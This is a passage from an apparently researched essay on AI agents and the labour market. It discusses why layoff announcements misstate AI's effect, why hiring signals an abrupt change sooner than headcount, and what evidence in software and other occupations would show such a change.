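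Employers also have reasons to misstate the cause. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales, and the French Treasury, DG Trésor, notes that some firms use AI as cover for other motives. Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because a firm that simply hires fewer people has nothing to announce. The Stanford and French studies suggest that most of the adjustment happens through reduced hiring.

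The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) nevertheless uses these numbers to estimate lost wages in each state. It multiplies AI-attributed cuts by average salaries, and acknowledges that it leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work. Nationally, announced job cuts of all kinds were down 41% on 2025, and unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

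### What a jump would look like

Employment could fall slowly even if agents' abilities improved suddenly. Suppose 2% of workers in an occupation leave each month and firms replace all of them. If dependable agents led every firm to halve its hiring overnight, headcount would be only about 11% lower after a year. Hiring is therefore a better indicator of an abrupt change than headcount, and a stable headcount, as in France, doesn't rule one out.

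Hiring can also halve for other reasons, as it did in Canadian coding jobs before ChatGPT. Convincing evidence of a jump would have to show hiring in an occupation falling within months of agents becoming dependable at its work, while similar occupations where agents are not dependable carry on as before and output holds up or rises. If output fell too, a recession would be the likelier cause. Prices would probably fall later, once competitors had also cut their costs.

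Even a clear break in the trend would take time to appear in published studies. Stanford published its June data in August, and the Banque de France published its March data in October. If firms had begun to change their hiring when Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, the first good evidence would appear in early 2027 at the earliest, and slow adoption could easily add years.

The missing jump is therefore very little evidence about work outside coding. The Canadian data, the most recent of the three, end in August, when the best agent had passed about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Anyone who expects a jump once clients can accept agents' work after a quick look should not have expected one by then.

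The records are stronger evidence for software, but mainly against a simple version of the argument in which longer runs alone are enough. As METR's horizon lengthened, the employment gap kept widening at much the same pace. The records don't rule out the version that depends on supervision, because even at OpenAI, agents still failed at more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks in October. There would be strong evidence against that version if agents completed, say, 90% of day-long tasks at ordinary software firms and a year later hiring, output and prices in programming were all still on their old trends.
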